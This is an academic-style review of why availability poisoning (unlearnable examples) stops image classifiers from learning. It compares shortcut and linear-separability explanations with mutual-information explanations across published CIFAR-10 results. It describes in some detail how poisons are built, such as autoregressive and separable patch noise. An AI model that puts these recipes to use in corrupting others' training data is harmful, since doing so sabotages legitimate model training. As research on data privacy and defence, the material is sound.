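# Why availability poisoning prevents learning: theoretical accounts

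## Availability poisoning and what needs explaining

Availability poisoning alters training data so that a model trained on it performs badly on clean data in general. In the form theorists have studied most, the poisoner adds a faint pattern to each image and leaves its label correct. A poisoned photograph of a frog still looks like a frog to a person. Yet a neural network trained on fifty thousand such pictures can fit them well and then misclassify most clean pictures, sometimes doing no better than random guessing.

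The technique grew out of worries about privacy. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, cite a private company that collected more than three billion face images without consent to build commercial recognition models. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, proposed that owners add noise to their pictures before uploading them, so that nobody who scrapes the pictures can learn from them.

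The terms "attack" and "defence" can be confusing here because the poisoner is usually the owner of the data. *A Survey on Unlearnable Data* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) follows a convention that calls the poisoning a defence and any attempt to learn from poisoned data an attack, while many papers that propose poisons call them attacks. The terms "poisoner" and "victim", from *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021), are clearer. In that paper's threat model, the poisoner can perturb the victim's training data but does not know the victim's architecture, starting weights or training routine. The victim then trains a new network from scratch. Most experiments let the poisoner perturb every training image.

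Several related techniques also tamper with data but have different aims. A backdoor attack plants a trigger, such as a small shape in the corner of some training images, so that the trained model behaves normally on clean inputs and goes wrong only when the trigger appears. Targeted poisoning makes a model misclassify particular test images chosen by the attacker in advance. In *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks*, Hapuarachchi and Xiong (2026) call this an integrity attack and contrast it with generalisation attacks, their name for availability poisoning. Ordinary adversarial examples perturb the inputs of a model that is already trained. "Dirty-label" attacks change the training labels, which explains why the network gives wrong answers, but the failure needs another explanation when the labels are correct.

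### Notation and the poisoner's objective

Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten equally common classes, so random guessing scores 10%. In the notation used here, X is a clean image, Y is its label and X' = X + δ is the poisoned image, where δ is the perturbation. A classifier f = h∘g consists of a feature extractor g, which turns an image into a vector of several hundred numbers called its features, and a final linear layer h, which turns those features into a class. The clean features are Z = g(X) and the poisoned features are Z' = g(X').

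Each pixel holds three colour values on a scale from 0 to 255. The usual limit on δ lets each value change by at most 8, about 3% of the range. Researchers write this as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 because they rescale colours to lie between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues treat changes within this limit as invisible to people.

Within that limit the poisoner wants to solve a problem with two levels:

maximise over δ: the average of L( f(x; θ(δ)), y ) over clean images x with labels y,

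where θ(δ) minimises over θ: the sum of L( f(xᵢ + δᵢ; θ), yᵢ ) over the training set.

Here L is the loss, which grows as the network's prediction departs from the label, and θ stands for the network's weights. The first line describes the poisoner, who wants the victim's trained network to do badly on clean images. The second describes the victim, who fits the poisoned images as well as possible. Solving the problem exactly is infeasible for deep networks, because each improvement to δ would require the poisoner to differentiate through the victim's entire training run. Every practical method therefore uses a substitute for the exact solution, and these substitutes have little in common.

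### How poisoners make the noise

Error-minimising noise (EM), from Huang and colleagues, lowers the training loss, and its objective does not include clean test loss. The poisoner trains a stand-in network for a few steps, then changes each image to make the network more confident in the correct label, and alternates the two until the training error is close to zero. The image changes are made with projected gradient descent (PGD), which uses the gradient of the loss to move every pixel a small step and clips the result to the permitted range. Huang and colleagues reasoned that an image with almost no loss produces almost no gradient, so the victim's network has nothing to learn from it.

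Fowl and colleagues instead take a network already trained on clean data, freeze it, and use 250 steps of PGD to raise its loss on each training image. The results are ordinary adversarial examples with their original labels, and the method is called adversarial poisoning (AP). A second version pushes every image of one class towards the same other class. Huang and colleagues had tried error-maximising noise made with 20 steps, and reported that it could not stop a network from learning when each image got separate noise. With more steps and with data augmentation built into the crafting, Fowl and colleagues reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-18 (an 18-layer convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 to 6.25%. They also relabelled the poisoned images with the wrong classes that the frozen network assigned to them, and found that networks trained on this set did almost as well as networks trained on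 clean data, which means that the perturbations carry usable features of the wrong class.

*Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (Yuan and Wu, 2021) introduced the neural tangent generalisation attack (NTGA), which stays closest to the two-level problem. In theory, the training of an infinitely wide network can be described using a fixed function of pairs of images, the neural tangent kernel, which measures how similarly the network's outputs on two images respond to changes in its weights. NTGA replaces the trained network with this theory's prediction. The inner problem then has a closed-form solution, so the poisoner can raise the clean loss directly by gradient ascent on δ.

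Autoregressive noise (AR) needs no network, no optimisation of the noise and no sight of the data. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Perturbations for Data Poisoning*, start from a border of random values and slide a 3-by-3 window across the image. In each position the first eight values fix the ninth through a weighted sum:

xₜ = β₁xₜ₋₁ + β₂xₜ₋₂ + … + β₈xₜ₋₈.

Each class has its own weights β, with one set per colour channel. The same rule generates the noise for two frog images, but the noise differs because the random borders differ. Although the noise looks intricate, a filter made of the eight weights followed by −1 returns exactly zero everywhere on noise generated with those weights. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues limit the overall size of the perturbation (the square root of the sum of its squared values) to 1, whereas the other methods cap each value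 separately. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, this limit allows about 4.6/255 per value, although individual values may exceed 8/255.

The measurements also include four other poisons. REM, from *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022), minimises the loss of a victim who uses adversarial training, which means training on images freshly perturbed at each step to raise the loss. SEM, stable error-minimising noise, targets the same kind of victim. GUE treats poisoning as a game in which the poisoner moves first and the victim responds. TUE adds a term that separates the noise of different classes, and its effect is meant to carry over to training without labels.

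### What happens to test accuracy

In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each of these poisons and tested it on clean images.

| Training data | What the noise is built to do | Clean test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 94.45% |
| Random noise | nothing | 94.11% |
| EM | lower the training loss | 24.17% |
| NTGA | raise the clean loss of a very wide network | 23.11% |
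| REM | lower the loss under adversarial training | 22.94% |
| AR | follow a fixed rule for each class | 17.41% |
| SEM | as REM, more stably | 14.78% |
| GUE | win a game against the victim | 12.04% |
| TUE | separate the classes of noise | 11.25% |
| AP | raise the loss of a network trained on clean data | 11.21% |

Random noise costs a third of a percentage point. The designed perturbations cost seventy points or more.

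Small differences within the table mean little because the figures change with the training recipe. AP scores 11.21% here but 6.25% in Fowl and colleagues' own tests. EM scored 19.93% in Huang and colleagues' experiments, and Yuan and Wu reported 33% for NTGA. An account of poisoning has to explain the fall from 94% to about 20%, but not why SEM beats AR by under three points.

The 6.25% also matters because it is below the 10% that a network would score by guessing. To do reliably worse than chance, a network must have learned something related to the true classes that leads it to wrong answers, which fits the relabelling experiment. Fowl and colleagues also found that networks trained on their poisoned images could not classify the clean originals of those same images. This differs from ordinary overfitting, where a network memorises its training images and does poorly on new ones.

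Random noise is harmless only when each image gets its own pattern. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report that test accuracy drops to around 10% when every image of a class gets the same random pattern. This noise is no larger than before, but it now predicts the label. Huang and colleagues report that a network trained with class-wide random noise does learn something useful at first, and that stopping training after about 15 passes through the data largely avoids the damage.

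### Entropy, mutual information, covariance and KL divergence

Several explanations of these results use four quantities from probability and information theory, which a toy example can introduce. In this example, the clean feature Z is 1 if an image shows fur and 0 if it does not, and half of all images show fur. Poisoning flips Z at random in one image out of ten, which gives the poisoned feature Z'.

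The entropy of Z, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), measures the uncertainty about Z, where p(z) is the probability of the value z. If Z has two equally likely values, its entropy is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin. Knowing Z makes Z' much less uncertain, because the two agree nine times in ten. The remaining uncertainty, the conditional entropy H(Z'|Z), is 0.469 bits.

Mutual information is the difference between the two, I(Z, Z') = H(Z') − H(Z'|Z), here 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. If the perturbation had flipped the feature in four images out of ten, mutual information would be 0.029 bits, and at five out of ten it would be zero.

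The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution P is from another, Q: KL(P‖Q) = Σ p log₂(p/q). Here P is the actual joint distribution of Z and Z', in which (0,0) and (1,1) have probability 0.45 each, and (0,1) and (1,0) have 0.05 each. Q is the joint distribution if Z and Z' were independent, with probability 0.25 for every pair. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(1.8) + 0.1 × log₂(0.2) = 0.531 bits. This equals the mutual information calculated earlier, because mutual information is defined as the KL divergence between the actual joint distribution and the independent one. The order of the distributions matters, and swapping P and Q gives 0.737 bits.

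Covariance is a cruder measure because it captures only the linear relationship between two numbers. It is the average of the product minus the product of the averages, here 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. If the perturbation flipped the feature in every image, covariance would be −0.25, but mutual information would return to one bit because Z' would again determine Z completely. High mutual information between clean and poisoned features therefore does not by itself guarantee correct answers, since a classifier that treated Z' as Z would be wrong every time.

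The covariances between all pairs of coordinates of a feature vector form a matrix Σ, whose diagonal holds the variance, or spread, of each coordinate. If the features of a class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution in d dimensions, their entropy is ½ log₂((2πe)^d det Σ), where the determinant det Σ grows with the volume the features fill. In one dimension, halving the standard deviation lowers the entropy by exactly one bit. This formula connects the argument that poisoning works by lowering mutual information with the observation that poisoned features of one class bunch together.

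### What an account has to cover

Yu and colleagues asked what the different kinds of poison share, given that EM perturbations are chosen to lower a loss, AP perturbations to raise one, and AR perturbations are generated without one. Their answer was that even a linear classifier can sort the perturbations by label. Other proposed answers are properties of the features or of the poisoned distribution as a whole. Any such property must be absent from random noise drawn separately for each image and, presumably, present in class-wide random noise.

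A theory also has to explain why such small changes are enough. Fowl and colleagues halved their perturbation limit to 4/255 and still cut a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.56% to 40.14%. A frog in a poisoned image is still plainly visible, and the network could in principle learn from it.

The effect of network depth is harder to explain. Zhu and colleagues trained a two-layer fully connected network, which reached 56.15% accuracy with clean data, 55.78% with AP and 56.75% with AR. The two poisons barely affected this network, though they ruin a ResNet-18. Since the images were the same in both cases, the explanation must involve the network as well as the images.

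An explanation must also account for the training procedure. Compressing the poisoned images as JPEGs, or using adversarial training with a matching perturbation limit of 8/255, brings a ResNet-18 back above 80% accuracy on every poison in the table. The images therefore still contain most of what a classifier needs, so a theory that poisoning destroys this content cannot be right as it stands.

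## Linear separability: poison as a shortcut

Yu and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that a linear classifier can sort the perturbations by label, regardless of how a poisoner makes them. Networks trained by gradient descent tend to fit simple predictive patterns rather than complicated ones, so a network trained on poisoned images learns the perturbations instead of the image content. It then fails on clean images, which lack the perturbations.

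The middle step comes from earlier research on shortcut learning. Yu and colleagues cite image classifiers that failed to recognise cows in pictures without grass, and language models that used the word "not" to predict a negative label. Unlike the grass, which is visible and separate from the cow, the perturbation is faint and covers the cow itself. Yu and colleagues concede that they had no direct evidence that networks take shortcuts of this kind, so they needed to provide some through their experiments.

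### Fitting the noise without the images

A linear classifier gives each class k a score wₖ·x + bₖ and picks the class with the highest score. For CIFAR-10, wₖ contains 3,072 weights, one for each colour value in the image. A dataset is linearly separable if some choice of weights and biases gives every example its correct label, and training accuracy measures how close a dataset comes to this. Training accuracy is informative on CIFAR-10 because the classifier has about 30,000 parameters to fit 50,000 examples, so it cannot memorise arbitrary labels.

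Yu and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the perturbations alone, each labeled with the class of its image. It reached 100% training accuracy on EM, NTGA, targeted AP and DeepConfuse (an older poison whose noise comes from a trained generator network), and 91.5% on untargeted AP. A linear classifier fitted to clean images reached only 49.9%. A two-layer network reached at least 99.9% on every set of perturbations and 70.1% on the clean images.

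When Yu and colleagues crafted new EM and AP noise using networks with the smooth tanh activation function instead of ReLU, linear classifiers still fitted between 92.7% and 100% of it. This suggests that the separability isn't just a product of ReLU, which makes a network's output piecewise linear in its input.

Separability also explains the contrast between the two kinds of random noise. Class-wide patterns are separable as long as no two classes share one, but patterns drawn separately for each image are not.

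### Why an invisible pattern can dominate

An invisible perturbation that changes each colour value by at most 8/255 can have about the same Euclidean length as turning one pixel from black to white. If all 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image change by the full amount, the length is √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74. The single-pixel change alters three colour values by 1 each, which gives a length of √3 ≈ 1.73. A poison called One-Pixel Shortcut changes a single pixel, the same one in every image of a class. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (2023), in *What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, trained a ResNet-18 on data poisoned this way and measured 15.35% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images.

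Length alone does not make a pattern easy to find, since the image is much longer than the perturbation. What matters is that the pattern lines up with a template and the image does not. Suppose that every image of a class receives a pattern v, whose entries are +ε or −ε at random, and that the classifier uses v itself as the template. The score of a poisoned image is then

v·(x + v) = v·x + v·v.

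In the second term, each entry is multiplied by itself, so every product is positive and the total is dε², where d is the number of colour values. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, this is 3.02. In the first term, the random signs make most of the image cancel out, so the term averages zero over random choices of v. Its standard deviation is ε‖x‖, which is 0.87 for a uniform mid-grey image and at most 1.74 for any image. The second term grows in proportion to d, while the standard deviation of the first grows only with √d, so faint noise has a greater advantage in larger images.

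Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023), in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, proved a theorem of this kind about the poisoned images, where earlier work had looked at the noise alone. Take N images with colour values between 0 and 1, in C classes. Give every image of a class the same pattern, with each entry independently +ε or −ε with probability one half. The poisoned dataset is then linearly separable with probability at least

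1 − NC(2e^(−dε²/18) + e^(−d/32)).

A second theorem covers patterns made of k regions, each of a single constant value, and has k in place of d.

For CIFAR-10 at the usual limit of ε = 8/255, the guarantee is uninformative. The exponent dε²/18 is only 0.17, so the formula gives roughly 1 − 500,000 × 1.69, which is far below zero. With the same number of images and classes, the result would be positive only if ε exceeded about 73/255, or if ε stayed at 8/255 and each image had at least about 253,000 colour values (roughly 290 by 290 pixels). In the paper's experiment, however, a linear classifier that used the ten patterns as its templates correctly labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 images.

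Both theorems assume one random pattern per class, whereas EM, AP and most other poisons tailor the noise to each image. For these poisons, the paper measures how similar the two kinds of noise are but gives no proof. The theorems also address only the first step of the shortcut argument. They show that a linear rule fitting the data exists, but not that a deep network trained on the data will learn it.

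### Poisons built to be separable

If separability causes the failure, separable noise made without any network or photographs should work as a poison. To build such noise, Yu and colleagues chose a different corner of a hypercube for each class, scattered random points around it, and stretched each cloud in a different random way. They then enlarged each coordinate into an 8-by-8-pixel patch, assembled each point's patches into an image, and scaled the result to a Euclidean length of about 1.30.

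A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 images with this noise scored 13.54% on clean images, compared with 94.69% when trained on clean data. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, which has much larger images, the noise reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 11.0%. Generating the noise took under three seconds on an ordinary processor, while EM and AP each needed more than seven hours for the ImageNet subset.

Yu and colleagues concluded that linear separability is a sufficient condition for poisoning, but one of their own experiments contradicts this. When they drew a separate noise value for every pixel instead of using patches, the noise was still linearly separable by class, but test accuracy stayed high when they trained with random crops and horizontal flips, the standard ways of varying training images. A crop shifts the noise by a few pixels, so per-pixel noise no longer lines up with its template,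 while an 8-pixel patch still largely overlaps its old position. The pattern must therefore still predict the label after crops and flips have moved it, which separability in the stored images does not guarantee.

Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, tested the same idea with a different construction, called PIL after the paper's title. The poisoner trains a linear classifier f on clean images and then adjusts the noise δ for each image to reduce

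λ · CE(f(δ), y) + (1 − λ) · KL(f(x − δ), uniform),

and publishes x − δ. CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. The first term is small when f can predict the label from the noise alone. The second is small when f, given the published image, considers all ten classes equally likely, so it removes whatever a linear classifier could have read from the picture. The usual setting is λ = 0.9.

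Making this noise requires no deep network, yet it cut a ResNet-18's clean test accuracy from 92.11% to 12.77% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.70% to 2.11% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. Generating the noise for the whole CIFAR-10 training set took 41 seconds. When Liu and colleagues tested each term by itself, clean test accuracy was 13.12% with only the first and 90.71% with only the second. Hiding the linearly readable content of the images, as the second term does, therefore did almost no harm. The damage comes from adding a readable label signal, as the shortcut account predicts.

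### Does the victim become linear?

Liu and colleagues go further and propose that poisons work by making the victim network itself behave more like a linear model, which limits what it can learn about images. They measured linearity indirectly, using the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). This attack on trained networks calculates the gradient of the loss once and moves every colour value by the same small amount in the direction that raises the loss. The gradient predicts the effect of this step exactly for a linear function, but for a strongly curved one it is accurate only close to the starting point, so the step may achieve less. They therefore took a larger drop in accuracy under FGSM as a sign of a more linear network.

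In the main comparison, half of the training images carried PIL noise and half were clean. A step of 1/255 lowered the resulting network's test accuracy by 44.4 points, from 89.73% to 45.33%. A control network trained on clean images alone lost 28.0 points. The extra loss was 16.4 points for PIL and ranged from 9.6 to 25.4 points for seven other poisons.

These results are weak evidence for linearity. A network that has learned to respond to patterns of size 8/255 is likely to react strongly to other changes of that size, whether or not it combines them linearly. Liu and colleagues also examined the Jacobian, the matrix of sensitivities of a network's outputs to each colour value, and found that training on PIL raised its largest singular value from 69.03 to 72.76 and its smallest from 0.334 to 0.799. These increases show that the network became more sensitive, but not that it became more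 linear. The effect was also less consistent when a smaller share of the data was poisoned. With 30% of the images carrying targeted AP noise, a step of 1/255 lowered accuracy by 28.03 points, compared with 28.10 for the control.

The half-poisoned networks still classified about 90% of clean images correctly, so the comparison cannot show that linearisation causes networks to fail. Linearity alone would not produce near-random accuracy either, because even linear classifiers trained on poisoned data keep more than 30% accuracy on clean images.

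### Learning speed

The claim that networks prefer simple patterns can be stated in terms of gradients. As Huang and colleagues reasoned for EM, an image with almost no loss produces almost no gradient, so a pattern that gradient descent fits early leaves little gradient for learning anything else. This predicts that poisons do more damage when they are learned quickly, and a 2022 workshop paper by Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues, *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective*, reports that they do.

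The training curves only partly support this account. With Yu and colleagues' synthetic patches, clean test accuracy is low throughout training, as expected if the network fits the noise from the start. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues found that with AR noise and class-wide random noise, test accuracy peaks early and then falls to chance. A vanishing gradient can explain why such a network stops learning about images, but not why it loses an ability it already had.

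Liu and colleagues also compared the weight updates produced by poisoned images with those produced by the clean originals, which gives a rough idea of when the model learns the noise. A cosine similarity of 1 means that the two updates point the same way, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The similarity started between 0.62 and 0.73 for all eight poisons and was within 0.1 of zero after ten passes through the data. After four passes, it was 0.125 for EM but 0.971 for AR. Yet AR did more damage, leaving the victim model with 17.57% test accuracy, compared with 24.82% for EM. If this similarity is a fair guide to when the model learns the noise, the speed of that learning does not predict which of two differently designed poisons will do more damage.

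### The autoregressive counterexample

AR noise is also the clearest exception to separability. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues repeated the fitting test on a larger set of poisons by subtracting each clean image from its poisoned version and training a linear classifier on the difference. The classifier reached between 99.9% and 100% training accuracy on every poison except AR, where it reached only 39.58%, well below the 53.88% it reached on clean images. Yet a ResNet-18 trained on AR-poisoned images scored just 13.77% on clean ones.

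Each value in AR noise is a weighted sum of its neighbours, so if a perturbation δ obeys the rule of a class, −δ obeys it too. When the random border values are as likely to be negative as positive, δ and −δ are equally common. A template has trouble with this noise because if it gives δ a high score, it gives −δ an equally low one. The label depends on how neighbouring pixels relate to each other, not on which pixels are bright. A small convolutional filter detects these relations wherever they occur, and a simple two-layer convolutional network is enough to separate the classes of AR noise.

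In 2026 Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurements and also fitted a linear classifier to the poisoned images, as Sandoval-Segura and colleagues had done in 2023. This second test is closer to the victim's situation, because the victim never receives the noise on its own. The table gives the classifier's training accuracy in both papers.

| Poison | Noise alone, 2023 | Noise alone, 2026 | Poisoned images, 2023 | Poisoned images, 2026 |
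|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | – | 53.94% | 47.99% |
| EM | 100% | 99.32% | 100% | 99.37% |
| NTGA | 100% | 99.94% | 31.48% | 95.02% |
| REM | 100% | 92.97% | 77.21% | 81.46% |
| AP | 100% | 86.53% | 62.40% | 56.96% |
| AR | 39.58% | 42.09% | 53.97% | 48.13% |

Both papers support the AR result, and a linear classifier fits AR images almost exactly as well as clean ones. AP is a less obvious exception. Its noise is fairly separable by itself, but when the noise is added to photographs, a linear classifier fits them only about nine points better than clean images. AP is still among the most damaging poisons. The 2023 figures use the targeted version of AP. Yu and colleagues found the untargeted version harder to fit, so the choice of version may explain some of the difference between the two papers' results on AP noise.

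The two figures for NTGA images, 31.48% and 95.02%, cannot both come from the same data and procedure, and neither paper explains the difference. Another experiment in the 2023 paper supports the higher figure. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues trained a linear classifier on poisoned images, removed each image's components along the classifier's ten templates, and then trained a ResNet-18 on the result. For NTGA images, this raised clean test accuracy from 40.78% to 82.21%, which would be surprising if the classifier had found no linear pattern in them.

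This method, called orthogonal projection, also directly tests what a linear pattern contributes, because it deletes only ten of 3,072 directions. On the synthetic patches of Yu and colleagues, accuracy recovered from 25.75% to 87.99%. For class-wide random noise it rose from 10.03% to 90.37%, about the same as the 90.16% that clean images reach after the same projection. The linear pattern was clearly responsible for the failure to learn in these two cases. For EM noise tailored to each image, accuracy recovered only partly, from 24.56% to 65.17%. The projection did little for AP, where accuracy rose from 7.96% to 14.74%, and nothing for AR or REM. The results for AP and REM are harder to interpret, since a classifier trained on whole images may not find the directions along which the noise alone is separable.

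### Common, sufficient or necessary

Linear separability is common among poisons, even those not designed to have it. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues suggest that separable noise is an easy solution for an optimiser to find, and they point out that AR noise comes from a fixed rule, not an optimiser.

Separability is sufficient only under certain conditions. The PIL ablation and the synthetic patches show that a linear label signal can ruin a deep convolutional network if that signal survives crops and flips, but the experiment without patches shows that separability in the stored data is not enough. More separable noise is also not reliably more harmful. Zhu and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.03 between the separability of the noise and the drop in accuracy it causes.

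A poison's noise does not have to be linearly separable for the poison to work. AR is an effective poison, and two research groups have found its noise to be less linearly separable than clean images.

AR noise may still be a shortcut, since a shortcut need not be linear. Liu and colleagues tested networks trained on poisoned images by adding perturbations from randomly chosen training images to clean test images. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the perturbation's label. The network trained on AR images scored 99.52%, so it relied almost entirely on the noise rather than the picture, as expected if the noise is a shortcut. Networks trained on PIL and NTGA images scored 96.36% and 88.49%.

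REM gave the opposite result. A linear classifier can correctly classify at least 93% of REM noise, but a network trained on REM images followed the transplanted noise only 17.97% of the time. The network had not learned to recognise the noise independently of the image, and may have relied on combinations of the noise and the image beneath it. Linear separability of the noise therefore does not show that the victim network uses the noise by itself as a signal.

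Dropping linearity also makes "simple" harder to define. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues propose that effective perturbations are simple but not necessarily linear, and the 2023 detection paper by Zhu and colleagues similarly points to patterns that a two-layer network can fit. This explanation needs a measure of simplicity that does not depend on the victim's failure, because defining "simple" as "whatever the victim learns" would make it circular. One such measure is how easily a small network can fit the perturbations, but the result depends on the type of network. AR noise, for example, is easy to fit with two convolutional layers but hard to fit with a linear classifier.

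AP does not fit well even with this broader definition. A network that relies on a shortcut should do about as well as guessing on clean images, where the shortcut is missing. Networks trained on AP can do worse than guessing, so something in the clean images must resemble what they learned from the noise. Fitting a model to the noise alone cannot reveal this resemblance, which depends on how the network's features for clean images relate to its features for poisoned ones.

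## Mutual information between clean and poisoned features

Zhu and colleagues (2026) consider the mutual information I(Z, Z') between an image's features before and after poisoning. They claim that effective poisons always lower it, and that this is why the poisons work. During training, the final layer h learns to classify poisoned features, but at test time it must classify clean ones. If the clean features carry little information about the poisoned ones, what h has learned should be of little use.

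This account does not require the noise to be simple or linear, so it can cover AR and AP, the two poisons that fit the separability account worst. It explains accuracy below chance less well, such as the 6.25% that Fowl and colleagues measured for AP. If Z and Z' were fully independent, a victim network that had fitted its training data would score about 10% on clean CIFAR-10 images. A lower score is closer to the effect of the toy perturbation that flips every feature, which leaves mutual information at its maximum.

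### Other quantities with similar names

Poisoning does not change I(X, Y), the information that clean images carry about their labels, because the poisoner does not alter the test images. It also does not reduce I(X', Y), the information that poisoned images carry about their labels. A label with ten equally likely values carries log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, and noise that predicts the label can supply all of them.

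The mutual information between a network's input and output measures how much the output depends on the image. Zhu and colleagues contrast their approach with a 2025 poison by Wang, Tian and colleagues that minimises this quantity.

Older research compares the input with a hidden layer. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, estimated how much information each layer T of a small network contains about the input, I(X, T), and about the label, I(T, Y), by sorting each neuron's output into 30 equal intervals. Later researchers found serious problems with such estimates, and some of these problems also affect I(Z, Z').

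### How the measurement works

Zhu and colleagues train a victim network on the poisoned images and keep its feature extractor g. They pass each clean image and its poisoned version through g to get the feature vectors z and z'. In a ResNet-18, each vector contains 512 numbers.

Nobody can estimate mutual information reliably from such long vectors without further assumptions. The error of standard estimators shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples and d the number of dimensions, so halving the error at d = 512 would take 2⁵¹² times as many images. Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, proposed a different quantity that avoids this problem:

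SI(Z, Z') = the average of I(θ·Z, φ·Z') over random directions θ and φ.

Each dot product reduces a vector to a single number, which makes mutual information much easier to estimate. The directions θ and φ are independent because the measure could miss a relationship completely if both vectors were projected onto the same direction. For example, if a and b are independent Gaussian numbers, the vector (a, b) fully determines (b, −a), but the projections of the two vectors onto any shared direction are independent.

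For each of 2,000 pairs of directions, Zhu and colleagues sort both projections into 100 equal bins, which makes a grid of 10,000 cells. They then compute the KL divergence between the actual shares of images in the cells and the shares expected if the two projections were independent. They do this separately for each class and average the results over the ten classes.

The averaging over classes leaves out part of I(Z, Z'). Zhu and colleagues assume that a feature vector can belong to only one class, and conclude that the average within classes equals the whole. However, if the poisoned features determine the label, as they nearly do once a network has fitted its training set, the chain rule for mutual information gives

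I(Z, Z') = I(Z, Y) + I(Z, Z' | Y).

Averaging within classes captures only the second term, which measures how well the features of a clean frog image identify its poisoned version among those of other frogs. The first term measures how well clean features distinguish frogs from ships, which matters more directly for test accuracy. This term would be 3.32 bits for every poison, and would cancel out in comparisons, if clean features of different classes never overlapped, but that is doubtful for networks that misclassify most clean images.

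Because a single estimator may mislead, Zhu and colleagues repeated the measurement with three others. A kernel density estimator replaces the bins with a small bell curve around each data point. A nearest-neighbour estimator uses the distance from each point to its third-nearest neighbour. The mutual information neural estimator (MINE) trains a small network T to give high scores to genuine pairs (z, z') and low scores to mismatched ones, and calculates

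E[T(genuine pairs)] − log E[exp T(mismatched pairs)],

which can never exceed the true mutual information. The values differ between estimators, but the overall pattern is similar. Clean data have high estimates, effective poisons have lower ones, and Zhu and colleagues' own poison has the lowest. ENTF, a poison that targets adversarial training and leaves a normally trained ResNet-18 at 91.96% accuracy, also has a high estimate, as the account predicts. All four estimators work on the same kind of random projections, though, so their agreement supports the choice of histogram and not the slicing.

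### Estimates for a ResNet-18

The table lists Zhu and colleagues' histogram estimates for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The MI gap and the accuracy gap are how far MI and accuracy fall below their values for clean training data. MI-UE, the poison that Zhu and colleagues designed from their account, pulls the features of each class together.

| Training data | Estimated information | MI gap | Accuracy gap (points) |
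|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.7122 | – | – |
| Random noise | 0.6747 | 0.0375 | 0.34 |
| EM | 0.6400 | 0.0722 | 70.28 |
| REM | 0.6290 | 0.0832 | 71.51 |
| NTGA | 0.6126 | 0.0996 | 71.34 |
| TUE | 0.6094 | 0.1028 | 83.20 |
| GUE | 0.5895 | 0.1227 | 82.41 |
| AP | 0.5871 | 0.1251 | 83.24 |
| SEM | 0.5747 | 0.1375 | 79.67 |
| AR | 0.5622 | 0.1500 | 77.04 |
| MI-UE | 0.4969 | 0.2153 | 84.50 |

All nine poisons have lower mutual information estimates than random noise. These include AR, the clearest exception to linear separability, so the information account fits AR better than the separability account does.

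The sizes of the MI gaps fit the account less well. Random noise barely reduces accuracy, yet its MI gap is half that of EM. Between random noise and EM, the MI estimate falls by only 0.035 while accuracy falls by 70 points. Between EM and MI-UE, the estimate falls by 0.143, four times as much, but accuracy falls by only another 14 points. This second drop is small partly because accuracy cannot fall much below 10%. Even so, the account would need to explain why a small loss of information barely affects accuracy while a slightly larger loss sharply reduces it.

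Some individual poisons also don't fit the pattern of lower estimated mutual information going with lower accuracy. AR has the lowest estimate of the eight earlier poisons, but the victim model still reaches 17.41% accuracy. TUE has a considerably higher estimate, yet the victim reaches only 11.25%. The estimates for NTGA and TUE differ by 0.003, while the accuracies differ by 12 points.

Differences as small as 0.003 may be due to chance. Goldfeld and Greenewald proved that using m random pairs of directions adds an expected error of at most M/(2√m), where M is the most information any pair of directions carries. For 2,000 pairs, this bound is 0.011 × M. The actual error may be much smaller, but the bound does not rule out that NTGA and TUE, or AP and GUE, would swap ranks if the measurement were repeated with new directions.

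### The rank correlation

Zhu and colleagues summarise the relationship with a Spearman rank correlation of 0.78 between the MI gap and the accuracy gap. This statistic ranks the items by each measure, takes the difference d between the two ranks of each item, and calculates

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of items. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated rankings give about 0.

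The correlation of 0.78 is calculated over ten items, the nine poisons and random noise. Random noise is last in both rankings and MI-UE is first in both, so removing them leaves the sum of squared rank differences at 36, of which AR contributes 16 and TUE 9. But the denominator falls from 990 for ten items to 720 for nine and 504 for eight. Removing random noise therefore lowers the correlation to 0.70, and removing MI-UE as well lowers it to 0.57.

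These lower figures are worth considering for two reasons. Including harmless noise, which was expected to rank last, mainly tests whether the measure separates poisons from non-poisons. Zhu and colleagues also designed MI-UE to have low mutual information, so its place in the ranking is unsurprising. Its strength as a poison is evidence for their account, but that evidence comes from an intervention and should not also count as an independent observation.

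Separability still does worse on the same items. Zhu and colleagues report 0.03 for the separability of the noise and 0.28 for that of the poisoned images. Both figures exclude random noise, so they should be compared with 0.70, not 0.78.

| Items compared | MI gap | Separability of noise | Separability of poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine poisons and random noise | 0.78 | – | – |
| Nine poisons | 0.70* | 0.03 | 0.28 |
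| Eight earlier poisons | 0.57* | −0.17* | 0.02* |

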